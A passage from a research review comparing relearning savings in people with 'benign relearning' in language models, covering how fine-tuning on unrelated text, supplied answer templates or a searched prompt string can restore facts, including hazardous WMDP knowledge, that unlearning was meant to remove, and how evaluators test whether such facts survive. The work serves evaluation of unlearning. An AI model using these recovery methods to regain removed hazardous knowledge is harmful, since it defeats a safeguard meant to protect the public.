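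However, Cousineau had just finished 15 sessions with the old shapes when he first saw the new ones, so we can't tell how much of the general benefit had lasted since 1999 and how much came from those sessions. The recent practice reduces N, the effort of learning new material, which makes L − N too large as an estimate of the general skill that lasted 22 years and N − R too small as an estimate of his memory for the old shapes. The evidence for specific savings is therefore stronger than the evidence for a lasting general skill, provided that the new shapes were no harder and his old habits didn't interfere. Alternating between old and new shapes would have balanced the practice.

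His savings also depend on the measure. Maxcey and colleagues calculated how much longer he took for each additional shape on the screen, which excludes anything that takes the same time regardless of the number of shapes. On this measure he restarted close to his final level, not at the level of the 12th session. They suggest that overall response time includes some processes that people must relearn each time. If so, his slow start was partly a lack of warm-up, and he had forgotten very little about how to search for those shapes.

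### Learning to correct for a disturbance

Much of the research on relearned skills concerns *motor adaptation*, in which people learn to correct for a disturbance to their movements. In a typical experiment, a person steers a cursor to a target without seeing their hand. The experimenter rotates the cursor's path, for example by 30° to the right, so the person has to reach 30° to the left. In other experiments, a force pushes the hand sideways. Once the person has adapted, the experimenter removes the disturbance until they reach normally again, a stage called *washout*, and then brings it back. People often adapt faster the second time.

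Without washout, participants would begin the second round with some of the correction still in place. *Explaining Savings for Visuomotor Adaptation* (Zarahn, Weston and colleagues, 2008) showed that savings can survive washout. Eight people made 80 reaches with a 45° rotation, 40 with no rotation to wash out the correction, and 80 more with the original rotation. At the average learning rates, each reach would remove about 16% of the remaining error in the first round and about 47% in the second.

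A simple model of adaptation can't produce this result:

next correction = a × current correction + b × error

Here a is the share of the correction that a person retains from one reach to the next, and b is the share of the error that they learn from. Suppose a is 1, b is 0.2 and the rotation is 30°. The first three errors are then 30°, 24° and 19.2°. If washout returns the correction to zero and a and b stay the same, the errors in the second round will be identical. The person can learn faster only if something else has changed. If b had doubled to 0.4, for example, the errors would be 30°, 18° and 10.8°.

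Zarahn and colleagues also tried a model with a fast and a slow process, each with fixed values of a and b. It explained only 1.5% of the savings after washout, but 65% in six other people who made eight reaches with the opposite rotation instead of a washout. The model did better for this group because a few such reaches can cancel a correction without removing its slower part. They concluded that experience had changed how people learned. But they tested only the original rotation, so the participants might have become better at that rotation alone or at rotations in general.

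### Changing the second task

There are several things a person could have kept from the first round. They might have stored the correction itself, or remember deliberately aiming to one side. They might have become more sensitive to errors of a familiar size and direction, and so correct more of each one. Or they might have learned how rotations work in general. These accounts make different predictions about a second rotation in the opposite direction:

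| What the person kept | Same rotation | Opposite rotation |
|---|---|---|
| A stored correction | Faster | No faster, and perhaps wrong at first |
| An aiming strategy | Faster | Wrong at first if they reuse the old aim, then perhaps faster |
| Sensitivity to familiar errors | Faster if they made the same errors before | Faster if washout caused the same errors |
| General knowledge of rotations | Faster | Faster |

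The prediction about washout comes from Herzfeld, Vaswani and colleagues (2014), in *A Memory of Errors in Sensorimotor Learning*. Someone who has learned to reach 30° to the left will miss on the left when the experimenter suddenly removes the rotation. A rotation to the left would cause the same error, so the person may be better prepared for one even though they have never experienced it.

Herzfeld and colleagues tested this with groups of ten. People who had previously learned either the same rotation or the opposite one adapted faster than beginners. But the benefit of the opposite rotation disappeared when a short wait before washout made people's washout errors smaller. Learning the same rotation also gave no benefit if the experimenter introduced it gradually, so that people learned the correction without making large errors. That is hard to explain if savings come from a stored correction.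 *Savings for visuomotor adaptation require prior history of error* (2016) reports a similar result from an experiment that varied errors and successful actions separately. Earlier errors were necessary and sufficient for savings, while repeating the successful action was neither.

Morehead, Qasim and colleagues (2015), in *Savings upon Re-Aiming in Visuomotor Adaptation*, argued that savings come from remembering a strategy. They gave groups of ten people a rotation of 15°, 30°, 45° or 60°, then a washout, then the same rotation again. Only the 45° and 60° groups showed savings. In another experiment, people said where they were aiming before each reach. Early in the second round with a 45° rotation, they corrected for 28° more than they had early in the first, and their stated aims accounted for 24° of that gain. The remaining 4° was not statistically significant, though a group of ten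 could easily miss a small effect.

Morehead and colleagues also turned the cursor red whenever the rotation was on. People with the 45° rotation corrected for 19° more on the first reach of the second round than on the first reach of the original round. They hadn't yet made an error in the new round, so greater sensitivity to errors can't explain this gain.

In their last experiment, people learned a 15° or 45° rotation and later faced a 30° rotation in the opposite direction. On the second reach, nine of the ten people in the 45° group moved the wrong way and made their error worse, much like someone who sees 96 and gives the old answer, CHAIR, when the new one is BOOK. The 45° group soon dropped the old aim and learned the new rotation faster than the 15° group. They seem to have kept both a specific correction, which hurt them at first, and a more general readiness to change their aim.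 The size of the general benefit is uncertain because the comparison group had also learned an opposite rotation, which might have slowed it down.

These results conflict with those of Herzfeld and colleagues, who found savings with a 30° rotation. A strategy also doesn't easily explain why a short wait before washout would remove the benefit, since people would still know how to aim. But the tests they report compare each group with beginners. A significant benefit in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the two groups differed, especially with ten people in each.

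### General knowledge of rotations

In *Motor Task Variation Induces Structural Learning*, Braun, Aertsen and colleagues (2009) looked directly for learning to learn. One group made 800 reaches while the rotation changed at random every eight reaches, between −90° and +90°. The rotations averaged zero, so no single correction would have helped. Yet this group then learned a fixed 60° rotation faster than people who had practised reaching without rotation.

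The random series included some rotations close to 60°, which people might have remembered. Braun and colleagues therefore gave a third group the same amount of practice with 60° rotations in both directions, but mixed them with disturbances that also stretched and skewed the cursor's movements. This group did worse on the 60° rotation than the group that had practised only rotations. The benefit apparently came from learning that the disturbances were all rotations, much as people learned lists faster when the lists followed a familiar rule.

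That knowledge also reduced interference. When the rotation switched to 60° in the other direction, people without this practice learned it more slowly than the first rotation, while the random-rotation group had much less trouble.

Varied practice doesn't always help. In another experiment by Herzfeld and colleagues, a sideways force changed direction either slowly or rapidly. People learned more from each error when the force changed slowly and less when it changed rapidly. Learning from an error is useful only if the disturbance is likely to still be there on the next reach. Braun and colleagues kept each rotation for eight reaches, which gave people time to benefit from correcting for it.

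The general benefit may also be largely strategic. Bond and Taylor (2017), in *Structural Learning in a Visuomotor Adaptation Task Is Explicitly Accessible*, repeated the training with varied rotations and found that the advantage on a new rotation came entirely from deliberate changes of aim. People may not need to practise reaching to gain this advantage. In *Reciprocal facilitation between mental and visuomotor rotations*, people who practised rotating images in their heads later adapted better to a rotated cursor than people who practised telling colours apart.

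Other general benefits are narrower. *Structure learning in action* describes a study in which people wore a variety of distorting lenses while either walking on a treadmill or balancing. The walkers later did better at walking around obstacles while wearing lenses, but the balancers did not.

### Savings without a deliberate strategy

Researchers have disagreed about whether savings also occur when people aren't deliberately changing their aim. *Reexposure to a sensorimotor perturbation produces opposite effects* reports that deliberate aiming improved in the second round while unconscious adaptation became weaker. The experimenters also isolated the unconscious part with a *clamped* cursor, which moves at a fixed angle whatever the person does. People's reaches drift the other way even when they know this and try to ignore the cursor, but in this experiment they drifted less the second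 time.

Avraham and Ivry (2025), in *Interference Underlies Attenuation upon Relearning in Sensorimotor Adaptation*, traced this decline to washout. In experiments with 236 people, relearning was weaker after a washout with normal feedback, but not after one without a visible cursor. A long period of ordinary reaching beforehand even weakened first learning. So the weaker relearning reflects memory of the washout, and does not show that people had lost all trace of the first round.

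Ordinary reaching can slow this kind of adaptation, which complicates the usual advice to give people plenty of practice before the experiment. If people do very little ordinary reaching before the first round and a lot during washout, the second round will look worse for that reason alone.

Two other studies did find savings in unconscious adaptation. *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* found savings when people had too little time to plan a new aim. *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning* found savings of about 14% among 40 people on reaches where they had to aim straight at the target.

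Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, propose two unconscious processes, one that automatically recalibrates movements and another that shifts a person's aim. They made people start moving 250 milliseconds after the target appeared, too soon to work out a new aim. For one group, the rotated cursor appeared 1.5 seconds after the reach, a delay that largely prevents recalibration. This group relearned a 30° rotation faster. Another group saw a clamped cursor with no delay and relearned more slowly.

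This would explain the conflicting results, since the earlier studies that found savings probably allowed unconscious changes of aim. But both groups had the same disturbance twice, so the savings might be specific to the 30° rotation, or people might have become better at adjusting their aim to any rotation under time pressure.

A simulation does include a new disturbance. In *A context-free model of savings in motor learning*, Shahbazi, Codol and colleagues (2026) trained 40 artificial neural networks to move a simulated arm. The networks learned to counter a sideways force, then trained without it until the arm moved almost exactly as before. When they relearned the force, they started with smaller errors and improved faster than the first time. Networks that had first learned the opposite force showed no savings and started with larger errors than networks with no earlier force training.

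So specific savings can occur in a system that has no conscious strategy and doesn't get tired. Shahbazi and colleagues also found a shift in the networks' internal activity that outlasted washout. Pushing the activity further in that direction increased savings, and pushing it the other way reduced or abolished them. This is more direct evidence of a surviving trace than relearning speed alone. But the opposite force is a harsh control because its interference could hide a general benefit. A force with an unrelated pattern would be a better test. The simulation also doesn't show how much of the savings in people comes from such a trace.

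### What counts as an item in a skill

For Cousineau, the "items" were the shapes together with their roles as targets or distractors. In motor adaptation, the closest equivalent is the link between a particular disturbance and its correction, such as a 45° rotation to the right and a reach 45° to the left. The general part is whatever helps with other disturbances, including skill at re-aiming and knowledge of how rotations work.

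But if Herzfeld and colleagues are right that people remember errors, then the errors are the items. An opposite rotation is then not entirely new, because people may have made the same errors during washout. The faster learning in their opposite-rotation group is general if the item is the rotation, but specific if the item is the error. Subtracting one learning time from another can't distinguish these possibilities, so a researcher has to change the errors while keeping the rotation the same, as Herzfeld and colleagues did by introducing the rotation gradually.

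Mixing old and new items in one session, as Nelson did with word pairs, is also harder with skills. Morehead and colleagues note that people have great difficulty adapting to opposite rotations at once when the only cue to which one to expect is a colour. Experimenters therefore usually test the new disturbance at another time or on other people, which brings back the problems of order and unequal groups.

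One possible solution is to vary reach direction. Avraham and Ivry found that ordinary reaching weakened later adaptation only for movements in similar directions. In the same session, an experimenter could bring back the old rotation for some targets and introduce a new one for targets far from them. This would work best for unconscious recalibration, since someone who remembers how to re-aim could use that knowledge for every target.

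## Why does fine-tuning on unrelated text restore unlearned facts?

A language model can regain an unlearned fact after fine-tuning on text that doesn't contain it, which researchers call *benign relearning*. A person who relearns a list, by contrast, sees the old items again.

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) gives an early example from TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors. One of these authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, is credited with *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. After unlearning, a model completed a list of his books with "Tensor Law". The experimenters then fine-tuned it on questions that mentioned only *Promise by the Seine*, and it produced *Le Petit Sultan* again. Another model, which had unlearned material about Harry Potter, produced the name Hermione Granger again after fine-tuning on passages that never mentioned her.

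The researchers suggested that unlearning makes each word of a forgotten text less likely but leaves the associations between the words. In a small test, they taught a model strings of first names in which one pair, Anthony and Mark, kept recurring. After unlearning, fine-tuning on one name restored the other more easily when the two were more strongly associated. If this is the cause, text about the same subject should work best for restoring a fact.

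### Subject matter or training steps

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) tested the role of subject matter in BLUR, an unlearning benchmark, by fine-tuning models on texts of high, medium or low relevance to the forgotten material. Models that had unlearned Harry Potter trivia received passages about Harry, general text about wizards and magic, or 20 paragraphs of *lorem ipsum*, a mock-Latin filler. Models that had unlearned facts about 200 famous people received text about loosely related films and celebrities, text about car brands, or the same filler.

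The experiments used three unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to increase the model's error on the forget set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the answers to be forgotten as examples of what to avoid. SCRUB trains the model to depart from its original answers on the forget set but stay close to them on other data.

To measure recovery, they compared each answer with the one the model had given before unlearning. The score is the share of the original answer's words that reappear in the same order:

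| Unlearned material | Method | After unlearning | High relevance | Medium relevance | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter | NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter | SCRUB | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Famous people | Gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Famous people | NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
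| Famous people | SCRUB | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Hu and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning on more relevant text generally restores more unlearned knowledge, though they found that harmless text could also restore some hazardous knowledge. Their results for famous people fit the conclusion about relevance less well. Text about car brands worked about as well as text about celebrities. Filler text lowered the scores for all three methods, although the researchers wrote that every kind of fine-tuning had raised them.

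Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, noticed that the texts also differed in length. Each model was trained on its text only once, so a longer text meant more training steps, or updates to the model's weights. Scores also rose and fell during fine-tuning, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak. The team repeated the comparison with the same number of steps for every text and reported the best score at any step. Most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. Text of medium relevance often did nearly as well as highly relevant text, and on the Harry Potter benchmark the filler did about as well as either.

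Equalizing the number of steps was clearly right, for the same reason that Thune gave everyone the same amount of practice in his warm-up experiments. Reporting the best step is more debatable. It shows how much a determined person could recover, but it inflates the result for any text whose scores fluctuate a lot, so the tie with filler may be partly due to noise.

### The same question about other authors

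Yoon and colleagues suspected that the form of the text mattered more than its subject. For their main experiment they returned to TOFU, which has 20 questions and answers on each of 200 fictitious authors. They took a model that had learned all 4,000 pairs and made it unlearn ten authors, using gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. The test questions gave details about an author, such as birthplace and date of birth, and asked for the author's full name.

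They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on one of two datasets. One had other questions about the same authors, such as which city Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in. The other had questions whose answers were full names, as in the test, but only the names of authors the model had not unlearned, such as one born in Taipei.

To measure how alike two texts were, they counted the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other:

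similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer text)

The questions about the same authors had an average similarity of 0.23 to the test material, compared with 0.45 for the name questions about other authors. A score of 0.23 is low, because any two texts share some letters and so even unrelated writing scores above zero. In BLUR, the mock Latin scored about 0.18 against the forgotten material.

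An answer counted as a recovery only if it contained the author's exact full name. One set of results looked like this:

| Fine-tuning steps | Names recovered: other questions, same authors | Names recovered: same question, other authors |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

With ten authors, the drop from 80% to 70% is about one name, so it means little. The difference between the columns is much too large to dismiss this way, and name questions about other authors also restored more after all three unlearning methods. SCRUB removed the names soonest, but this fine-tuning could bring all of them back.

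Surprisingly, fine-tuning on the same-author questions didn't restore the missing names, even though the questions contain them. The fine-tuning data included Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's name next to his birthplace, yet the model couldn't produce the name when given the birthplace. The dataset that did restore names never mentioned him, and a model trained without the ten authors produced none of their names after fine-tuning on either dataset.

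Yoon and colleagues attribute the difference to syntax, but their two datasets differ in more than sentence structure. The name questions also match the test in the kind of fact they ask for and in going from a description to a person. A stricter experiment would use unfamiliar wording to ask for names and familiar wording to ask for other facts.

Another of their tests comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. They made a model unlearn a review article about enzymes that help regulate blood pressure. They then fine-tuned it on sentences from the article in which they had replaced the key terms with irrelevant ones, so that "enzymes" became "caravans" and "zinc ion" became "baroque ion". After about 24 steps, the model answered questions about the article almost as well as before unlearning. Nonsense that copied the form of the test questions restored much less, so similarity to the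 unlearned text seems to matter more than similarity to the test. However, the altered sentences still named one of the enzymes, so they kept some of the article's subject as well as its wording.

They also had a model unlearn Harry Potter trivia and then fine-tuned it on similar questions about other fictional worlds, such as when Frodo Baggins's birthday is. This restored the answers. Fine-tuning on passages about Harry Potter did little, even though the passages contained the answers to five of the ten test questions. Some scores ended up higher than before unlearning, which recovery alone can't explain. The original model had been trained only to predict text, so practice with trivia may have made it better at answering trivia in general. That would be the same kind of gain as L − N in people. Giving the original model the same practice would show how large the gain was.

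Similarity of form doesn't fully explain the results in BLUR either. The three Harry Potter texts had nearly equal similarity scores, between 0.18 and 0.19, which fits their nearly equal effects. But those scores are all low, and the same-author questions in TOFU had a higher score yet restored nothing. Mock Latin may have helped for another reason, perhaps that almost any further training moves a damaged model back toward its earlier behaviour.

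### How the opening words can block a name

A typical TOFU answer begins "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City" and ends with "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti". Yoon and colleagues call the opening the *template*, because many answers share it. Unlearning is meant to remove only the fact, which is the name at the end.

A language model writes an answer a piece at a time, and each piece depends on the ones before it. The chance of a complete answer is therefore:

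P(answer) = P(template) × P(name, given the template)

Suppose unlearning reduces the chance that the model produces the template to 1% but leaves a 90% chance that the right name follows it. The model will give the full answer only 0.9% of the time and will seem to have forgotten the author. If fine-tuning on other authors then raises the chance of the template to 90%, the model will give the full answer 81% of the time, although it has learned nothing new about this author. For an author it has never learned about, the chance of the right name is practically zero, so restoring the template will not help.

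Yoon and colleagues found this imbalance in their models by measuring the *loss* separately for templates and names. The loss is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the correct words. As unlearning went on, the loss on the templates grew relative to that on the names. Unlearning any answer pushes the model away from the shared template, but only a few answers push it away from any particular name.

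They also tested the explanation without any fine-tuning. When they supplied the template, the model continued with the right name about 90% of the time, even at stages of unlearning when it rarely produced the name by itself. This is strong evidence that the names had survived, since the template didn't contain them.

If the repeated wording is the problem, varying it should make unlearning more thorough. The researchers had another language model paraphrase the questions in the forget set, which reduced their similarity to the name questions about other authors from 0.45 to 0.22. Unlearning then raised the loss on templates and names about equally. After 50 unlearning steps, fine-tuning on name questions no longer restored any names. Supplying the template let the model produce 30% of the names after 25 unlearning steps and none later.

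Unlearning with paraphrased questions also did much less damage to the model's answers about the authors it was meant to retain, which complicates this result. Those answers scored 0.41 for overlap in wording, compared with 0.10 after unlearning with the original questions. The original procedure had evidently broken the model's ability to answer questions about almost anyone. Fine-tuning on the other authors repaired that damage, and after paraphrasing there was less to repair. The paraphrase test therefore supports both the template account and a general account of damage and repair. The test with supplied templates is more specific evidence for the template account.

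Models trained to refuse show the same pattern. Yoon and colleagues trained some models to reply that they didn't know the answer. These models stopped giving the names sooner than the unlearned models did, but recovered nearly all of the names within a few steps of fine-tuning.

### A comparison with warm-up in people

The template account resembles Irion's idea that some forgetting in people is only lost readiness for the task. Fine-tuning a model on name questions about other authors seems to restore that readiness, as a few minutes with different items was supposed to do in people.

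But a person's readiness fades on its own, whereas an algorithm suppressed the template in the model. The effect of fine-tuning also lasts, unlike that of warm-up, because the weights stay the same until further training.

Practice is also a weaker alternative explanation here than in a savings experiment, because in benign relearning the model never trains on the missing name, and practice with other names can't supply it. The procedure is closer to giving someone a reminder and testing their recall than to having them relearn. The risk of mistaking practice for memory is greater when the answers are easy to guess, or when fluent wording raises the score, as it does in BLUR.

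### Facts that share weights

The idea that training on some items can restore others is older than language models. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut described a small neural network that learned a set of associations and then partly lost them while learning new ones. Retraining it on a few of the old associations improved the rest too. A network stores many associations in the same weights, so repairing the weights for some associations partly restores the others.

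An invented example shows how this could work in unlearning. Suppose each fact's strength is the sum of a weight it shares with other facts and a weight of its own, and the model answers correctly when the strength is at least 6. The shared weight starts at 5. Two learned facts each have an individual weight of 4, and a fact the model never learned has an individual weight of 0.

| | Shared weight | Unlearned fact | Retained fact | Never-learned fact |
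|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 5 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| After unlearning one fact | 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| After fine-tuning on the retained fact | 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 + 0 = 4 |

Unlearning lowers the shared weight and the fact's own weight by 2 each, which also weakens the retained fact. Fine-tuning raises the shared weight and the retained fact's own weight by 1 each, restoring the retained fact to 9. The increase in the shared weight also brings the unlearned fact up to 6, which is enough for the model to answer again. The never-learned fact gains the same point but stays below 6. Although the repair is general, it reveals a trace specific to the unlearned fact, whose own weight is still 2.

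*When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) reports this kind of repair in *knowledge graphs*, which store facts as links between people, places and other entities. The models represented each entity as a list of numbers shared by all facts about it. Unlearning methods deleted a fact by changing the numbers for its entities, which also damaged the models' knowledge of true facts about them. Further training on true facts repaired this damage and moved the numbers back, and the deleted facts returned.

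On one graph, a model treated with the better of two existing methods regained about 76% of the knowledge it was supposed to lose, beyond what a model retrained without the deleted facts regained. That figure comes from the worst of 48 training set-ups. Fazel and colleagues roughly halved the figure by predicting the repair and allowing for it during unlearning.

In these graphs, the facts returned mainly through the entities they shared with the training data. The numbers representing each type of relationship, such as "born in", contributed little. In TOFU, training on questions of the same type restored a lot, while training on questions about the same author restored almost nothing. The two results are compatible if recovery happens through whichever weights unlearning damaged and later training repairs. Which texts count as "related" would then depend on the model and the unlearning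 method.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe these links as *coupling* between training examples. In its simplest form, the effect of one training step is:

change in fact A ≈ step size × (gradient of A · gradient of B)

Here B is the fact in the training step, and a fact's *gradient* lists how much its strength would change if each weight increased slightly. The dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding up the results. In the invented example, the weights are the shared one, the unlearned fact's own and the retained fact's own, so the gradients are (1, 1, 0) for the unlearned fact and (1, 0, 1) for the retained one. The dot product of these two gradients is 1, and the dot product of the retained fact's gradient with itself is 2. Fine-tuning on the retained fact therefore strengthens the unlearned fact by 1 point and the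 retained one by 2.

Huang and colleagues offer coupling as a candidate explanation of benign relearning and suggest that text on a related topic could be strongly coupled to the forgotten knowledge. Yoon and colleagues measured gradients in TOFU and found that the test questions' gradients were closer to those of name questions about other authors than to those of other questions about the same authors. Coupling is therefore compatible with either side of the dispute, and researchers can only determine which texts are coupled by measuring. The theory also covers only facts that a model learned through fine-tuning, not through its original training.

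Their own experiments tested a model's behaviour rather than its knowledge of facts. In one, they trained models to write with a positive tone, reversed the training until the tone was about as positive as at the start, and then trained them to be positive again. Models with longer initial training relearned faster, even though they restarted from similar scores. So models that behave alike can differ in what they have retained. Longer initial training may also have required a longer reversal, in which case the models also differed in their total amount of training.

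### Hidden facts and erased facts

A model can also lose access to facts without anyone trying to remove them. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model six facts about each of 100,000 fictitious people and then trained it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

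They then fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the original facts and tested it on the other half. It answered nearly all of them correctly when this retraining came after the first 150 steps of training on new people, and 96% when it came at the end. The model had kept most of the facts but lost what Zheng and colleagues call *task alignment*, the ability to apply its knowledge to a particular task.

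Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that facts can return without retraining on old material. They taught a model two sets of biographies and then trained it only on new people, whose answers overlapped with those in one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered as this training continued, and then slowly declined.

They reproduced this in a simple memory model, in which the cue for each fact mixes a part common to all facts with a part of its own:

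cue = √α × common part + √(1 − α) × individual part

The larger α is, the more the cues have in common. Training on new facts moves the internal representations of all the facts in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α. This makes the new answers more likely and hides the old ones, but it barely changes how the old facts differ from each other. At the lowest point, for most of the old questions, the model still ranked the correct answer above the other old answers.

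The shift begins to interfere once the model has learned the new facts individually. The network keeps each representation at a fixed size, so when the common part is large, the part specific to each fact must be small. Training then reverses the shift, and the model can recall the old facts again. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts accumulate and cause a slower, lasting loss. In a larger model trained on synthetic data, subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse.

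Neither study involved deliberate unlearning, but other evidence suggests that unlearning can hide knowledge too. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) attributes this to neurons that suppress the target knowledge without removing it. Later training on harmless data can undo the suppression. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, argue that unlearning trains a model to produce disrupted output whenever the input contains words from the forget set. This would explain why a single such word in a harmless question can disrupt the answer.

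### When little comes back

Benign relearning often restores only part of the forgotten material, and sometimes none. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, fine-tuning recovered the missing words more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but less often after heavier unlearning. In TOFU, success fell after about 40 steps of fine-tuning. This decline could come from the erosion that Palit and colleagues describe, in which the new material gradually damages the individual facts.

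*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports especially weak recovery after fine-tuning a small model on TOFU data about the authors it was supposed to remember. On a scale where lower scores mean more complete forgetting, this fine-tuning left the score at 0.19 when the model had unlearned with gradient ascent, lowered it from 0.18 to 0.15 with NPO, and raised it from 0.18 to 0.24 with a third method. Fine-tuning on the forgotten data itself raised all three scores to about 0.3. Yoon and colleagues may have recovered 70% to 80% of the names in their experiment because they fine-tuned only on name questions and tested only names, whereas the remembered authors' data covers many kinds of question.

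Heavier unlearning may have erased more of the individual facts, or it may have changed the model so much that a short fine-tuning run couldn't restore access to them. A failed recovery is consistent with either explanation. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned the model on other questions about the same authors and recovered no names, however long they continued. If they had tried only those questions, they might have concluded that the names were gone, but a few steps on name questions about other authors brought names back.

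## Which comparisons show that an unlearned fact survived in a language model?

An evaluator can test whether an unlearned model still holds a fact by fine-tuning it on that fact and measuring how quickly it relearns, or by fine-tuning it on other data and checking whether the fact comes back. Fast relearning may mean only that the model learns such facts easily, just as someone who has practised on many lists learns a new one easily. If the other data neither contain nor imply the fact, the model can't have relearned it from them. But the training may have restored the answer format, made the model better at guessing, or helped it work out the answer from related knowledge.

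Suppose a model has unlearned the year in which Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, and the test offers 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. Guessing will give the right year one time in four. The model may do much better if it retains the facts that Franco died in 1975 and that Juan Carlos succeeded him. It can therefore answer correctly, by guessing or by inference, even if no memory of the date itself survived.

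### Retraining on some forgotten facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, objected that relearning time has no reliable baseline. If a model regains its accuracy in 50 steps, we can't tell from that number whether unlearning hid the facts or removed them. So they designed a test on facts that the retraining leaves out:

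1. Choose facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the dates of unrelated events.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Fine-tune it on four fifths of them.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, Roger explains that fine-tuning should make the model "try" to answer. If unlearning only taught the model to withhold a whole class of facts, retraining it on 628 of them should restore accuracy on the other 157. If unlearning removed the facts, accuracy on those 157 should stay low.

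Deeb and Roger tested unlearning on the years of 20th-century events, exam questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Their model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, had learned these facts in its original training. They tried three unlearning methods. One combined gradient ascent on the forget set with normal training on other text, another (RMU) disrupted the model's internal activity on the chosen topics, and the third taught it wrong answers. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing.

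They measured the result on the held-out facts as:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with multiple-choice questions might help it too. For facts from the original training, the recovery rate was above 88% with all three unlearning methods when unlearning did little damage to other abilities. On the event years, retraining still brought back much of the held-out knowledge even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on retained material to 25%.

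The recovery rate gives some credit for guessing. Suppose that after retraining the original model scores 80% on the held-out facts, the unlearned model scores 70%, and a model that never learned the facts scores 30%. The recovery rate is 70 / 80, or 88%. Even a model with nothing left would get 30 / 80, or 38%. Subtracting the never-trained score from both gives a scale that starts at zero:

(70 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 80%

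Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect knowledge they knew was still in the model. They taught a model made-up birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then froze those layers, so the weights that had learned the birthdays couldn't change, and ran unlearning on the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to forget but was 82% on the others. Retraining quickly restored accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%, so the test detected the surviving knowledge even though unlearning had affected some people's birthdays much more than others'.

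They found much less recovery when they updated all of the model's layers both to teach it the birthdays and to unlearn them. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but it was below 35% after the other two methods, not far above what guessing would produce. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model more superficially than its original training does, so unlearning can reverse it more easily. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which use invented facts taught by fine-tuning, overstate how thoroughly unlearning removes ordinary knowledge. Their evidence for this comes from a single dataset of fine-tuned facts.

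### Guessing and the answer format

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which unlearning lowered a model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning the model on just five examples from the data it was supposed to retain raised its score to 62.4%. Five examples can't have taught it the answers to several hundred other questions.

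Guessing accounts for some of the 62.4%. If a model has the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its accuracy with four options is:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

A score of 62.4% then corresponds to a k of about 50%, and 29.9% to about 7%. Random guessing doesn't explain most of the recovery. But a model can do better than random guessing by ruling out wrong options, which may be too long or oddly worded.

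The forum post *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that only 40–47% of the recovered WMDP answers looked genuine on inspection. The others came with contradictory reasoning or broken text. They weren't necessarily guesses, because a damaged model might select the right option and then justify it badly, but multiple-choice accuracy evidently overstates how much usable knowledge has returned.

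The scoring method also matters. Feng and colleagues scored the same relearned models by which letter (A to D) the model gave the highest probability, and by which answer's full text it gave the highest probability when it saw only the question. The models regained their original accuracy when scored by letter but not when scored by text, especially after unlearning with NPO. This resembles the difference between recognition and recall in people. Choosing the right letter still takes some information, but a model can get part of it from the options.

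Even a prompt can supply information. Some attacks search for a string of text that, when placed before each question, makes an unlearned model answer. Feng and colleagues searched for such a string using a model they had trained to memorize the answers to the WMDP biology test. The string raised the accuracy of an ordinary copy of the model, which had not had this training, from 39.9% to 53.8%. They took this as a sign that the string had carried answers from the trained model to the ordinary one, but it might instead have made the ordinary model better at multiple-choice tests in general. Repeating the search with a model that had never seen the answers would help separate these explanations.

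### Models that never saw the facts

A control model trained without the forget set measures learning-to-learn and warm-up effects together. The evaluator gives it the same fine-tuning as the unlearned model, and any gain it makes on the held-out facts can't be recovery because it never learned them.

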